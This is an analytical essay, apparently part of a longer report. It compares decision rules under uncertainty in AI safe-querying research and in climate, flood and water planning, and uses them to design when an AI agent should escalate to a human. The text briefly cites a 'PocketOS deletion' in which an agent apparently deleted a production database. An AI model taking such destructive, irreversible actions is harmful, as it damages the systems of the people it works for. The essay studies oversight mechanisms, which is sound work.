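Regret may be more useful for choosing a question than for deciding whether to ask one. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) studies a system that doesn't know exactly what its user values and keeps asking about the user's preferences until its largest possible regret is acceptably low. Policies chosen by minimax regret had much lower regret than maximin policies under the user's true preferences.

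*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) applies the idea to side effects. In its example, a robot must turn off a switch across a room. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening a door, but the robot doesn't know which of these its user would mind. It treats changing any feature of the room it hasn't been told about as forbidden, and it may ask the user one question covering up to *k* of these features.

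Suppose the known safe route takes 10 minutes, moving a box would cut this to 6, and crossing the carpet would cut it to 4. The robot may ask the user about only one of these shortcuts. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user forbids crossing it but would have allowed moving the box, which wastes 4 minutes. If it asks about the box, it could waste 6 minutes. Under minimax regret, it should therefore ask about the carpet.

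Comparing every question would take too long in a large problem. The paper's first theorem shows that its algorithm finds every route that could be best under some set of permissions, so the robot can ignore features that none of these routes would change. Two more theorems let the robot rule out many of the remaining questions without losing the best one. In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets, the method matched an exhaustive search whenever the researchers could run one. Its advantage over a simpler method was largest when the robot could ask about four features and all ten mattered.

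The robot can distinguish between cases because each room has different routes and obstacles. However, the method assumes that the robot knows exactly what each action will change, and that permission for one feature reveals nothing about another. The first assumption would have failed in the PocketOS deletion if the agent didn't realise that its command would affect the production database. Zhang and colleagues also measure the benefit of a question against a route already known to be safe. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drops the requirement of a known safe route and aims to minimise the average number of questions needed to find one or prove that none exists.

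### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses a worst-case rule to decide when an agent should defer to a mentor, who may be a person. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world. At each step, it takes the most probable models until they cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%, and finds the plan with the best worst-case result among them. It then estimates what the mentor would achieve in a model drawn at random according to its beliefs. The agent defers if this estimate exceeds the plan's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

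Cohen and Hutter assume that the true model of the world and the mentor's true policy are both among those the agent considers. They prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. They don't give a maximum number of deferrals, and a falling probability doesn't imply one. If the probability at step *t* were 1/*t*, the expected number of deferrals would grow without limit, though very slowly.

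Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, never be the first to cause such an event, even if nobody has described the event to it. This is because the agent also considers a model identical to the true one except that all reward stops once the event occurs. Past experience can't count against this model, because the event has never happened. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the model in its set, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero.

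This can account for outcomes missing from the agent's list only if the set of models is rich enough to represent them. The computation is also intractable in general. A worthwhile action can be as unprecedented as a disastrous one, so the agent would have to leave unprecedented actions of both kinds to the mentor.

### Guarantees from asking for help

Work on learning from repeated decisions often uses "regret" for a different quantity, the total reward that the best policy would have earned over *T* steps minus the total the agent earned. The usual goal is for this difference to grow more slowly than *T*, so that the average regret per step approaches zero. An agent that lost 10 units more than necessary in 1,000 of a million outages would have an average regret of 0.01. A single irreparable error can barely change this average, whereas Savage's rule is based on the largest regret in one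 decision.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) compare the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, with the chance a mentor would have had. Their main assumption is that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the added danger at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

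Their first theorem shows that if the agent asks the mentor in a shrinking share of cases, there are problems in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions. An answer about one region reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a little danger, but over a long run the wrong guesses make a catastrophe nearly certain.

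The second theorem adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn from examples. The agent can then approach the mentor's level of safety over longer runs while asking for help in a shrinking share of cases. It mostly follows the policy it has learned, but it asks the mentor when the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. This trigger uses a distance instead of a probability of being right, so it can separate familiar from unfamiliar cases, which plain maximin and minimax regret can't do.

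*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward in a world where some actions are irreversible. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). The table applies this bound to a million steps, leaving out constant factors that could make the numbers larger or smaller.

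| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Questions in a million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 32,000 |
| 10 | about 534,000 |
| 100 | about 934,000 |

These come from an upper bound, so an agent may need far fewer questions in practice. But describing the state of a company's software would surely take more than ten numbers, and with that many the theorem no longer guarantees much independence. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving the agent some examples to start with. They also note that the method requires measuring the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar ones perfectly.

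All these guarantees depend on someone answering the agent's requests for help. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain for a reward of zero. Acting can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first case, however unfamiliar, can have infinite expected regret. An agent that acts only on cases close to familiar ones can learn safely if its cases keep coming from the same distribution. But if every case is far from anything familiar, it cannot safely find out which actions would help, and the best it can do is abstain every time. An agent handling an outage cannot abstain safely, because the service stays down while it does nothing.

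## Do the methods lead planners to different and better choices?

The methods lead to different choices in the outage example, but that example has only two options and invented losses. Researchers in climate and water planning have applied several methods to a single, much larger problem. Sometimes the methods led to nearly the same plan. When the plans differed, the cause was often something other than the decision rule.

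### Lakes, oceans and unknown thresholds

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, simulated a lake that can absorb pollution up to an unknown threshold, beyond which algae take over and the lake may never recover. They compared the strategy with the highest expected utility, a precautionary approach, and three robust approaches. The first robust approach gives up some performance under the best-guess probabilities to depend less on them, the second aims to be good enough in a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open. All three robust approaches led to similar strategies.

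A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why a robust strategy can differ from the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose a town gains 1 unit of value from each tonne of pollution it releases and would lose 300 if the pollution ruined the lake. Engineers think the lake can take 100 tonnes, but see a 5% chance that it can take only 80. Releasing 100 tonnes has an expected value of 100 − 0.05 × 300, or 85, slightly more than the 80 from safely releasing 80 tonnes. If the chance is 20%, releasing 100 tonnes is worth only 40. Releasing 80 tonnes therefore gives up 5 units if the chance is 5% and gains 40 if it is 20%. The best choice changes at about 7%, and few engineers could justify an estimate of 5% over one of 7%. A strict precautionary rule might forbid any release, because nobody can rule out an even lower threshold.

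Lempert and Collins conclude that robust strategies may be preferable when the uncertainty is deep enough and the planner has a rich enough set of options. An agent has an equivalent of releasing 80 tonnes only if it can do something between applying the fix everywhere and paging the engineer, such as trying the fix on a single server.

In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) compared info-gap theory with Robust Decision Making. Hall had used the first and Lempert had helped develop the second, so each method had a sympathetic user. They tested four strategies for cutting emissions across 2,662 possible futures. They used a version of DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy, and added the risk that the Atlantic currents carrying heat north would collapse above an unknown level of carbon dioxide. In a draft of the paper, they report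 that the methods gave "similar but not identical policy recommendations". They note that the methods order their steps differently and differ in how they treat gains, losses and imprecise probabilities.

Sniedovich reviewed this draft in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* and objected that info-gap's search around an estimate was unnecessary, because four strategies and 2,662 futures give only 10,648 results, and a computer can check them all. This objection is fair, and it also applies to an agent with a short list of scenarios. Sniedovich also complained that the draft didn't specify how the model scored each strategy, so nobody could check the results.

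McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, also added a collapse of the Atlantic currents to DICE, but they kept a single probability distribution and changed how much weight bad outcomes received. One of their rules maximises

*β* × (expected utility) + (1 − *β*) × (average utility in the worst cases)

where *β*, between 0 and 1, is the planner's confidence in the probabilities. Another maximises expected utility but excludes any strategy whose worst cases are too bad. Both rules can recommend more spending on early emissions cuts than expected utility alone. They also led to the same strategies, within numerical accuracy, whenever they struck the same balance between average and worst-case results.

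The first rule is easy to apply to the outage example. If the agent's best estimate of *q*, the probability of a known fault, is 0.5, the fix has an expected loss of 30 and a worst loss of 60, while paging has an expected loss of 45 and a worst loss of 50. The weighted loss is 60 − 30*β* for the fix and 50 − 5*β* for paging, so the agent applies the fix if *β* is above 0.4, even if it doesn't fully trust its estimate of *q*.

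McInerney and colleagues averaged over a share of the worst cases because the single worst case kept getting worse as they sampled more futures. A maximin trigger would have the same problem, since an agent that imagined a thousand outages would find a worse one than an agent that imagined ten. McInerney and colleagues also found that information was worth more under the two cautious rules than under expected utility. An agent using either rule would therefore have more reason to ask a person who knows the answer.

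These results weaken the case for abandoning probabilities, because the planner can become more cautious while keeping them. McInerney and colleagues don't say which rule is best. They regard that as a value judgement for the decision maker.

### A hundred models of the climate and the economy

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models from published parts. The models combined five scenarios for population and economic growth, two climate models, five estimates of the damage from warming, and different assumptions about removing carbon dioxide from the air. For each model, they found the emissions path with the highest expected welfare, then tested that path in all 100 models.

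The path selected by minimax regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, earlier than about 80% of the candidate paths do. Expected peak warming on this path averages 2.2°C and stays at or below 2.6°C in every model. Across all the candidates, expected peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C.

Minimax regret favours fast cuts because emitting too much is the worse mistake in these models. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount causes about four times as much average regret as emitting that much less, and about fifteen times as much maximum regret. The highest regrets come mostly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so the rule depends heavily on those models, regardless of how likely they are.

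Rennels and colleagues also gave all the models equal probability and maximised expected welfare. The resulting path ends emissions nearly thirty years later, which they present as evidence that aversion to regret calls for faster cuts. But when they chose the candidate with the lowest mean regret, it too ended emissions in 2050, and this is hard to square with their explanation. By the definition of regret, across all the models

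mean regret = mean of the best welfare − mean welfare of the policy

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest mean regret must also have the highest mean welfare if both calculations use the same units and weights. A dislike of regret therefore can't explain a thirty-year gap between the two policies. The gap must come from different units or weights, or from different sets of candidates. The researchers optimised the equal-probability path freely but made the regret rules choose among the 100 existing paths.

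The comparison between minimax regret and mean regret is fairer, since both rules were applied to the same candidate paths. The paths they select are nearly identical until 2050. After that, the mean-regret path reaches net-negative carbon dioxide emissions several decades later than the minimax-regret path. For a government deciding what to do this decade, the two rules would give almost the same result.

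All these policies also fix the whole path at the start, so planners can't adjust it as they learn more. A government that could speed up its cuts after bad news might have less reason to cut so fast at first.

### Water for Sussex

Matrosov, Woods and Harou (2013) compared Robust Decision Making with info-gap theory in water planning, and the two methods selected different best solutions. *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management* (Roach, Kapelan and colleagues, 2016) cites this result and makes a similar comparison for Sussex North, a water-scarce part of south-east England. The options included a reservoir, desalination plants, new river abstraction points and the reuse of treated waste water. The study combined 72 river-flow scenarios with 4 demand scenarios to produce 288 possible futures, each 50 years long.

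A plan passed a scenario if the risk of a shortage was no higher than in the previous 50 years. For robust optimisation, the researchers used a search algorithm to find the cheapest plans that passed a given share of the scenarios. For info-gap, they tested 28,000 randomly generated plans. They ranked the scenarios by severity, started each plan in the middle and worked outwards for as long as it passed.

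The more robust plans from both methods always included a new abstraction point on the River Arun and a pipeline to refill an existing reservoir. The plans differed in what else to build first. Info-gap plans regularly included a large new reservoir, which would supply 26 million litres a day for £47.8 million. Robust optimisation plans usually included a waste-water scheme, which would supply 19 million litres a day for £36.7 million, and added smaller sources later. The info-gap plans cost more at every level of robustness.

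This was largely because the methods count passes differently. Suppose a plan passes four out of five scenarios and fails only the second most severe. Robust optimisation counts four passes. Info-gap starts at the middle scenario, reaches the two milder ones and stops at the failure, so it counts three and never tests the most severe one. A plan can easily fail a milder drought but pass a worse one, because a single severity ranking can't capture everything about a drought. For example, the milder drought may arrive before the new supply is ready, and the worse one afterwards.

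A plan's info-gap count can therefore never be higher than its full count. If both methods search the same plans thoroughly, the cheapest plan that reaches a given score under info-gap must cost at least as much as the cheapest that reaches it under robust optimisation. The higher cost is weak evidence about which method leads to better choices, because some of the info-gap plans probably pass more scenarios than their scores indicate.

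Roach and colleagues also tested Sniedovich's objection that info-gap results depend on a questionable starting estimate. They moved the starting point from the middle of the severity ranking to the upper and lower quartiles, and the recommended plans hardly changed, especially those with robustness above 50%. A plan that passes most scenarios will usually pass all three starting points and the scenarios between them. But Roach and colleagues expect the starting point to matter more when the range of uncertainty is larger.

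Southern Water, the local supplier, had already built the River Arun scheme and planned to add the pipeline in 2018, aquifer storage in 2020 and the waste-water scheme in 2026. Both methods recommended adding more water sooner. However, the study covered 50 years instead of the usual 25 and varied the timing of droughts, so the decision rules may not have caused the difference. Robust optimisation's score is also the probability that a plan passes if all 288 scenarios are equally likely, so a planner who assigned them equal probabilities would have chosen the same plans as that method.

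In an earlier project on the same region, Roach, Kapelan and colleagues (*Methods for Decision Making Under Climate Change Uncertainty*) counted as regret both money spent on a scheme that proved unnecessary and money not spent that would have prevented a failure. In early results, minimax regret led to a more stringent plan. Info-gap and the Laplace rule, which gives every scenario the same weight, favoured cost-effective plans that covered more of the scenarios. Info-gap therefore looked cheaper than minimax regret but more expensive than robust optimisation.

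Minimax regret was the cautious rule in Sussex, but in the outage example it makes the agent act, because different mistakes are worse in each case. In Sussex, running short of water is worse than building a reservoir too early, whereas in the outage table a needless page is worse than a failed fix. A designer therefore can't make an agent cautious just by choosing minimax regret.

Any of these methods can also miss a good plan that nobody has listed. *Decision Making Methods for Water Resources Management Under Deep Uncertainty* (Roach, 2016) describes a larger case for the supplier Bristol Water, with 31 options and 2,979 scenarios. With four options fixed in advance, planners could leave out each of the others or start it in any of 25 years, which gives more than 10³⁸ possible plans. Roach judged that random sampling, which had worked for Sussex, would be too likely to miss the best plans.

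### Changing the measure or the limit

Two planners who both prefer robust plans can still disagree about which plan is more robust. Roach and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Herman and colleagues in which robustness measures from different methods rated the same solutions differently. In 2018, McPhail and colleagues examined why such measures give different results. Rennels and colleagues cite that work to support the point that minimax regret is sensitive to the worst outcomes.

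The outage example shows how easily this happens. The table below applies six measures to the expected losses when *q* is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

| Measure | Apply the fix | Page the engineer | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest loss | 54 | 49 | page |
| Average loss | 30 | 45 | fix |
| Largest regret | 5 | 35 | fix |
| Cases with a loss of 45 or less | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | fix |
| Cases with a loss of 50 or less | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | page |
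| Gap between highest and lowest loss | 48 | 8 | page |

All six measures sound reasonable, but three favor paging and three do not. Someone who had already decided to page could find a measure to justify it, so a designer should choose the measure before seeing its result.

A trigger can also be more fragile than a ranking of plans. With a loss limit of 45, adding two pessimistic scenarios lowered the fix's pass rate to 57%, so an agent that required 75% switched from the fix to paging. The same scenarios lowered paging's pass rate from 60% to 43%, so a planner who picks the option with the higher pass rate would still choose the fix.

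The limit on acceptable performance is just as hard to set. Bristol Water aims to restrict customers' water use no more than once in 15 years. *Comparison of info-gap and robust optimisation methods for integrated water resource management* (Roach, Kapelan and Ledbetter, 2015) turns this into a limit of less than four months of restrictions in 50 years. Roach's later thesis allows restrictions for up to 8% of the time, or two years in 25. The first limit is about twelve times as strict, although both are based on the same promise to customers.

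In Sussex, the limit came from a simulation of the previous 50 years, which contained 20 days of shortage. If those 50 years had been wetter, the limit would have been stricter and the plan probably more expensive. An agent's loss limit would be equally arbitrary if a company based it on a few years of past outages.

### Testing the choices against real events

In all these comparisons, researchers judge plans inside their own models, often by a measure that one of the methods is designed to optimise. Real applications are rare. Oxera's *Adaptive planning for pathways through uncertainty* cites a 2021 review by Stanton and Roelich, which found only 37 case studies of infrastructure planning under deep uncertainty. About 80% described what planners could do, leaving about seven that reported actual use.

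A fairer test would apply each method to an old planning decision, using only the information available then. The researchers would fix the options, the performance limit and the final measure of success, such as the total cost of construction and shortages, before looking at what happened. They would also need to include an ordinary probabilistic analysis with the same options and scenarios. Otherwise, a method might do better only because its users had considered more droughts.

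Water planning is well suited to testing whether the methods lead to better choices, because the rain doesn't depend on which reservoir a company builds. Researchers could run the river flows that occurred through a model of each rejected plan and estimate how that plan would have performed. They can't do this nearly as well for climate policy, because different emissions would have produced a different climate.

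The harder problem is finding enough cases. If plans chosen by one method fail 5% of the time and plans chosen by another fail 10%, a conventional trial would need about 430 independent cases per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. British water companies revise their plans every five years, and neighbouring companies share the same droughts, so collecting that many independent cases from them would take a very long time.

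A company whose agents handle hundreds of outages a year could collect the data much sooner. It could assign triggers to new outages at random and compare the total losses. Old records alone would not be enough, because when an engineer took over, nobody learned what the agent's fix would have done. The company would learn most from outages where the triggers disagree, so it could save effort by randomising only those.

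## Do triggers set in advance work in climate and water management?

The climate policies that Rennels and colleagues compared fix every step at the start. Planners can instead commit only to the first steps and decide in advance which measurements would lead them to take the next step. This approach is the closest equivalent in planning to an escalation trigger. Governments have used it for over a decade to manage flood defences in London and the Netherlands and reservoirs in the American south-west.

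The best-known version is Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, which the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues introduced in 2013. In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) use the term "adaptation tipping point" for the point at which changing conditions stop a measure from meeting its goals. Planners draw the possible measures like a metro map, with interchanges where they could switch from one to another. They then choose a signpost, a quantity they can track, such as sea level, and a trigger, the value of the signpost at which they start the next measure.

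Otago Regional Council in New Zealand adds an earlier stage, a "signal" that the current approach is under strain. Under its definition, reaching a trigger can mean either changing the approach or only considering a change.

People using this method only have to agree on what to do if the sea rises by half a metre before 2080, without estimating how likely that is. People who disagree about the climate can agree on a response more easily than on a probability.

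### Starting early enough

A trigger has to come well before the tipping point, because the next measure takes time to put in place. Suppose a flood barrier protects a city until the sea has risen by 60 cm, and a replacement takes 15 years to build. If the sea rises by 1 cm a year, the city must start building by the time the rise reaches 45 cm. The table shows when the new barrier would be ready with this trigger and with a lower one.

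| Trigger | Sea rises 0.5 cm a year | 1 cm a year | 2 cm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 cm | 15 years early | on time | 7.5 years late |
| 30 cm | 45 years early | 15 years early | on time |

Neither trigger suits every speed of change. *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time* defines "on time" as late enough that the next step doesn't bring unnecessary costs, but early enough to prevent avoidable damage. An agent can likewise err in both directions, by asking needlessly or by acting when it should have asked.

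The time between checks matters too. If the city measures the sea only every five years, the rise could pass the trigger just after one check and go unnoticed until the next. To avoid ever being late, the city needs

trigger = limit − fastest yearly rise × (building time + time between checks)

If the sea rises by at most 2 cm a year, the trigger is 60 − 2 × 20, or 20 cm. The city has to judge the fastest plausible rise, much as someone using a credal set has to judge the lowest plausible probability, but it doesn't need a probability for each speed. This caution is expensive if the sea rises more slowly. At 1 cm a year, a trigger of 20 cm would produce a new barrier 20 to 25 years before anyone needed it.

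### London's flood defences

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, closes against storm tides, while walls upstream hold back ordinary high tides. As the sea rises, more ordinary tides will threaten those walls and the barrier will have to close more often, leaving less time to maintain the gates. The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, has therefore set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Raising the walls upstream would let more tides pass safely, so the higher walls must be ready before average closures exceed that limit.

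The Environment Agency published its first long-term plan for the Thames estuary in 2012. It checks the plan's indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency's ten-year monitoring review, covers ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and the number of barrier closures.

One indicator had fallen below its target. The agency wants at least 98% of the fixed defences to be in the required condition, but the share had dropped from 98.6% to 97.5% in five years. It promised to prioritise repairing the substandard ones. However, it maintains only 12% of these defences itself, and it has no express power to make the other owners do the work, except along a stretch covered by an 1879 law.

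The number of closures was harder to interpret. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter season of 2013–14, so a trigger based on a single year would have fired. But it had closed more than ten times in only two other years since 1982, and the review's figures imply that no ten-year average including that season could have exceeded 12. Most of the 2013–14 closures were also poor evidence of a rising sea, because they were made to reduce river flooding after very heavy rain. That was the reason for 38 of the 43 closures by 18 February 2014, according to the climate news site Carbon Brief. The agency plans to stop using the barrier for river floods in west London by 2035.

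The review found no statistically significant increase in yearly closures. Even so, the Environment Agency later brought two of its main deadlines forward, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
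| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The upstream deadline moved because of a simulation, which Brand and Haigh describe in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*. It generates many possible futures from sea-level rise, storm surges, river flow and the accuracy of tide forecasts, then counts the closures in each. It also includes natural tidal cycles, one of which lasts 18.6 years and can raise or lower the number of closures for years at a time.

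The agency therefore acted on a forecast of when it would reach the limit, not on a measured value. It had little choice, because closures may increase with almost no warning, and waiting for the increase would leave no time to raise the walls. The barrier had closed nearly 200 times by early 2021 and 221 times by the summer of 2026, so it closed only about four or five times a year in that period. Yet Rosanes's *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* cites Financial Times reporting that closures could reach 50 a year by 2035.

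The simulation still needs probabilities for storms and tides, but the agency did not try to determine how likely each climate scenario was. It planned for the highest official projection, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, and tested the plan against others. If the sea kept rising at the rate measured from 1990 to 2018, 3.6 mm a year, the total rise by 2100 would be only about 40 cm. But that rate is also consistent with the highest projection, which assumes that the rise will accelerate, so the measurements so far cannot rule out either outcome.

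The new deadlines may already be too late. In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026), again citing the Financial Times, reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates were closing more often than expected. A new barrier could take 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. Choosing an option by 2040 leaves exactly 30 years before 2070. With the same lead time, a barrier needed between 2050 and 2060 requires a decision between 2020 and 2030.

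If the estimate of 50 closures a year by 2035 is an average and not just a bad year, the barrier will reach its limit 15 years before the upstream walls are due. Rosanes adds that some officials doubt the walls are feasible, because so many landowners have to take part. So far, the agency says it is "actively assessing options" for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

The Environment Agency has made some preparations that don't depend on which option it finally chooses. Four of the seven options have very similar costs and benefits, so its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* calls for securing the right to land for every option until the agency chooses one. It also identifies two areas where a new barrier might go. Securing the land costs far less than building the wrong barrier or finding in 2040 that the best site has houses on it.

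### False alarms in noisy measurements

Planners can estimate in advance how often a trigger would go wrong. *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time* does this for a Dutch coastal flood policy. For each possible trigger value, it maps the probability of a false alarm and of a missed change, and then the consequences of acting on that value. Planners can use the result to judge how much to trust the monitoring before they rely on it.

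Averaging several readings makes a city less likely to act too early, but it delays action. Suppose the sea rises by 1 cm a year, the trigger is 45 cm, and each yearly reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 cm. A city that acts on the first reading above 45 cm has about an 8% chance of starting at least five years too early. Using the average of the last five readings nearly eliminates that chance, but the average reflects the sea level of two years earlier, so the city will typically start two years late. Lowering the trigger to 43 cm corrects the delay and keeps the chance of starting at least five years early at about 1 in 10,000.

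This calculation usually overstates the benefit of averaging because it treats each year's error as independent. An 18.6-year tidal cycle can push five readings in a row in the same direction. River flows posed a similar problem in the Thames review. Of the flows analysed, 93% had increased over 30 years, but the agency still couldn't tell whether the increases were natural variation or a lasting change.

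The calculation needs a probability for the measurement errors, which planners can estimate from past records. The errors are therefore a risk in Knight's sense, even where the speed of sea-level rise is uncertain. Planners don't need a probability for each speed, because they can repeat the calculation at every speed they consider plausible.

The barrier's rule for closing its gates is another trigger, on a much shorter timescale. Staff close the gates when the forecast water level, plus an allowance for forecasting error, would overtop the walls upstream. A larger allowance makes a flood less likely but leads to more closures that turn out to be unnecessary, which count towards the limit of 50. There are about 700 high tides a year, so the limit lets the agency close the gates for about 7% of them.

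Forecast accuracy therefore affects the much bigger decision about the walls. The plan assumes that by 2040 every high-tide forecast will be within 20 cm of the actual level. Almost all met that standard in the five years before the review. If the rest don't improve, the agency may have to raise the upstream walls sooner to make up for the unnecessary closures. An engineer's time similarly limits how many pages an agent can send, and an agent that diagnosed problems better would waste fewer of them.

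### Expert judgement in the Netherlands

The Dutch Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood protection and freshwater supply, relies more on expert judgement. Its Signal Group includes specialists from the national weather, statistics and environmental institutes. According to the Delta Programme's *Signal Group*, the group monitors physical and economic conditions, new technology and political preferences, and advises the Delta Commissioner each year on whether any of these is a reason to change the strategy.

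The group did warn of a possible acceleration in sea-level rise, which led the responsible minister to start a research programme in 2019, according to the Delta Programme's *The approach*. The programme ran for six years and studied what a rise of between 0.5 and 5 metres would mean for the coast, flood safety and fresh water, as the Delta Programme's *Sea Level Rise Knowledge Programme* describes. Starting research may have been the right response, since building for 5 metres because of an early warning could waste an enormous amount of money, but it is closer to Otago's "consider a change" than to starting the next measure.

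A panel can notice things that nobody chose to measure. In 2021, the group's report covered that summer's floods in the province of Limburg, lessons from the pandemic, and new climate projections (Delta Programme (2021) announced that the commissioner would respond the following spring). A numerical trigger could not have drawn attention to a pandemic unless someone had thought to include pandemics. But a panel that meets once a year can't respond quickly, and its members may disagree about what counts as a signal.

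*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt* uses the Dutch system to illustrate five tests for a signpost. The three technical tests are whether people can measure it, whether it changes early enough, and whether it is reliable. The other two are "convincibility", which is whether decision makers will believe it, and "institutional connectivity", which is whether it fits the institutions that have to respond, since even a precise measurement is of little use if the office that receives it can't act on it.

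There is still little evidence that the Dutch approach leads to better decisions. *The practice of Adaptive Delta Management in the Netherlands* notes that researchers know little about how it works in practice. In *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise*, Dutch scientists and policymakers recommend investigating whether, and how much, early-warning systems can help people make timely decisions.

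### Lake Mead and automatic cuts

The clearest case of a numerical trigger firing is on the Colorado River. Lake Mead, a reservoir on the border of Nevada and Arizona, stores water for those two states, California and Mexico. In 2007, after negotiations with the seven states that share the river, the US Interior Department adopted guidelines that link water cuts to the lake's level. Every August, the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, projects the level for the following 1 January. The projection determines how much the three states' combined supply will be cut that year from the normal 7.5 million acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres).

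| Projected level | Cut in acre-feet | Share of normal deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,050 to 1,075 feet | 333,000 | 4.4% |
| 1,025 to 1,050 feet | 417,000 | 5.6% |
| below 1,025 feet | 500,000 | 6.7% |

In August 2021, the projection was about 1,066 feet. The bureau declared the first official shortage on the river, and cuts to Arizona and Nevada began in January 2022. The states had already agreed on the size of each state's cut, so nobody had to negotiate it that summer. Farmers and cities also had more than four months' notice.

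The trigger fired as designed, but the cuts were too small for the drought. A further agreement in 2019 had already raised the largest possible reduction for the three lower states to about 1.1 million acre-feet. In June 2022, the bureau's commissioner told the US Senate that users across the basin needed to save another 2 to 4 million acre-feet the following year to protect the reservoirs. Governments and water users then had to negotiate emergency savings, although a rule set in advance should make such negotiations unnecessary.

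The guidelines expire at the end of 2026, and the states missed a November 2025 federal deadline to agree on replacements. In January 2026, the Interior Department published a draft analysis of several alternatives without choosing one. Agreeing on who loses water is much harder when the reservoirs are already low and everyone can see who would lose most.

### Using the same ideas for an agent

The lead-time formula works for an agent when harm builds up gradually and the agent can measure the buildup. Suppose a database will fail when its disk is full. The disk fills by at most 1 percentage point a minute, the agent checks it every 5 minutes, and the engineer needs 20 minutes to respond. The agent should page the engineer when the disk is 100 − 1 × (5 + 20) = 75% full. It can do this without a probability that the disk will fill up, as long as the designer has a reliable figure for the fastest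 fill rate.

An earlier signal, say at 60%, could prompt the agent to save a backup and collect the logs. Like securing land beside the Thames, these steps make several later choices easier without committing anyone to a particular one.

The formula does not help when the harm happens all at once, as in the PocketOS deletion. For irreversible steps, the trigger has to depend on something the agent can check before acting, such as which systems an access token can change.

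An agent's designer should also decide who receives each request and what that person can do. Sending a page to a shared channel resembles asking hundreds of riverside landowners to raise their own walls. A named engineer with permission to stop the service is closer to the Colorado arrangement, in which the bureau knows each August what it must do. The designer still has to check that the response is strong enough, because even a perfectly timed page won't stop an attack if the engineer can only restart the service.

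The planners' experience is weaker evidence that a fixed trigger will work unattended. London's planners have had years to notice that their dates were wrong, and the main corrections came from people rerunning the projections. An agent working at night has to use the trigger it was given, and the signals it monitors may change in seconds.

However, agents make more decisions than climate and water planners do, so a bad trigger can be corrected quickly. The Thames plan has had only one full update since 2012, whereas a company could review its outages every month, including those in which the agent never asked for help.

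## Do sets of probabilities pick better cases to escalate?

Planners rarely find out whether another trigger would have done better, but machine-learning researchers can compare triggers on thousands of cases with known answers. This lets them test whether the width of a probability range reveals errors that a good single estimate misses.

Researchers usually test uncertainty scores with an accuracy-rejection curve. They rank cases by the uncertainty score a method gives them, remove the most uncertain 10%, then 20% and so on, as if escalating them, and measure accuracy on the rest. Suppose a fix would work in seven of ten outages. If an agent escalates two outages in which the fix would have failed, its accuracy on the other eight is 88%. If it picks two at random, its accuracy stays at 70% on average. The curve therefore rises if the score is useful and stays flat if it is no better than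 chance. Researchers often summarize the curve by its average height, called the area under the curve.

The curve depends only on the order of the cases. It doesn't show where an agent should stop escalating, and it counts every error equally. A credal set could therefore help by ordering the cases better or by supplying a better stopping point.

### From small samples to ensembles

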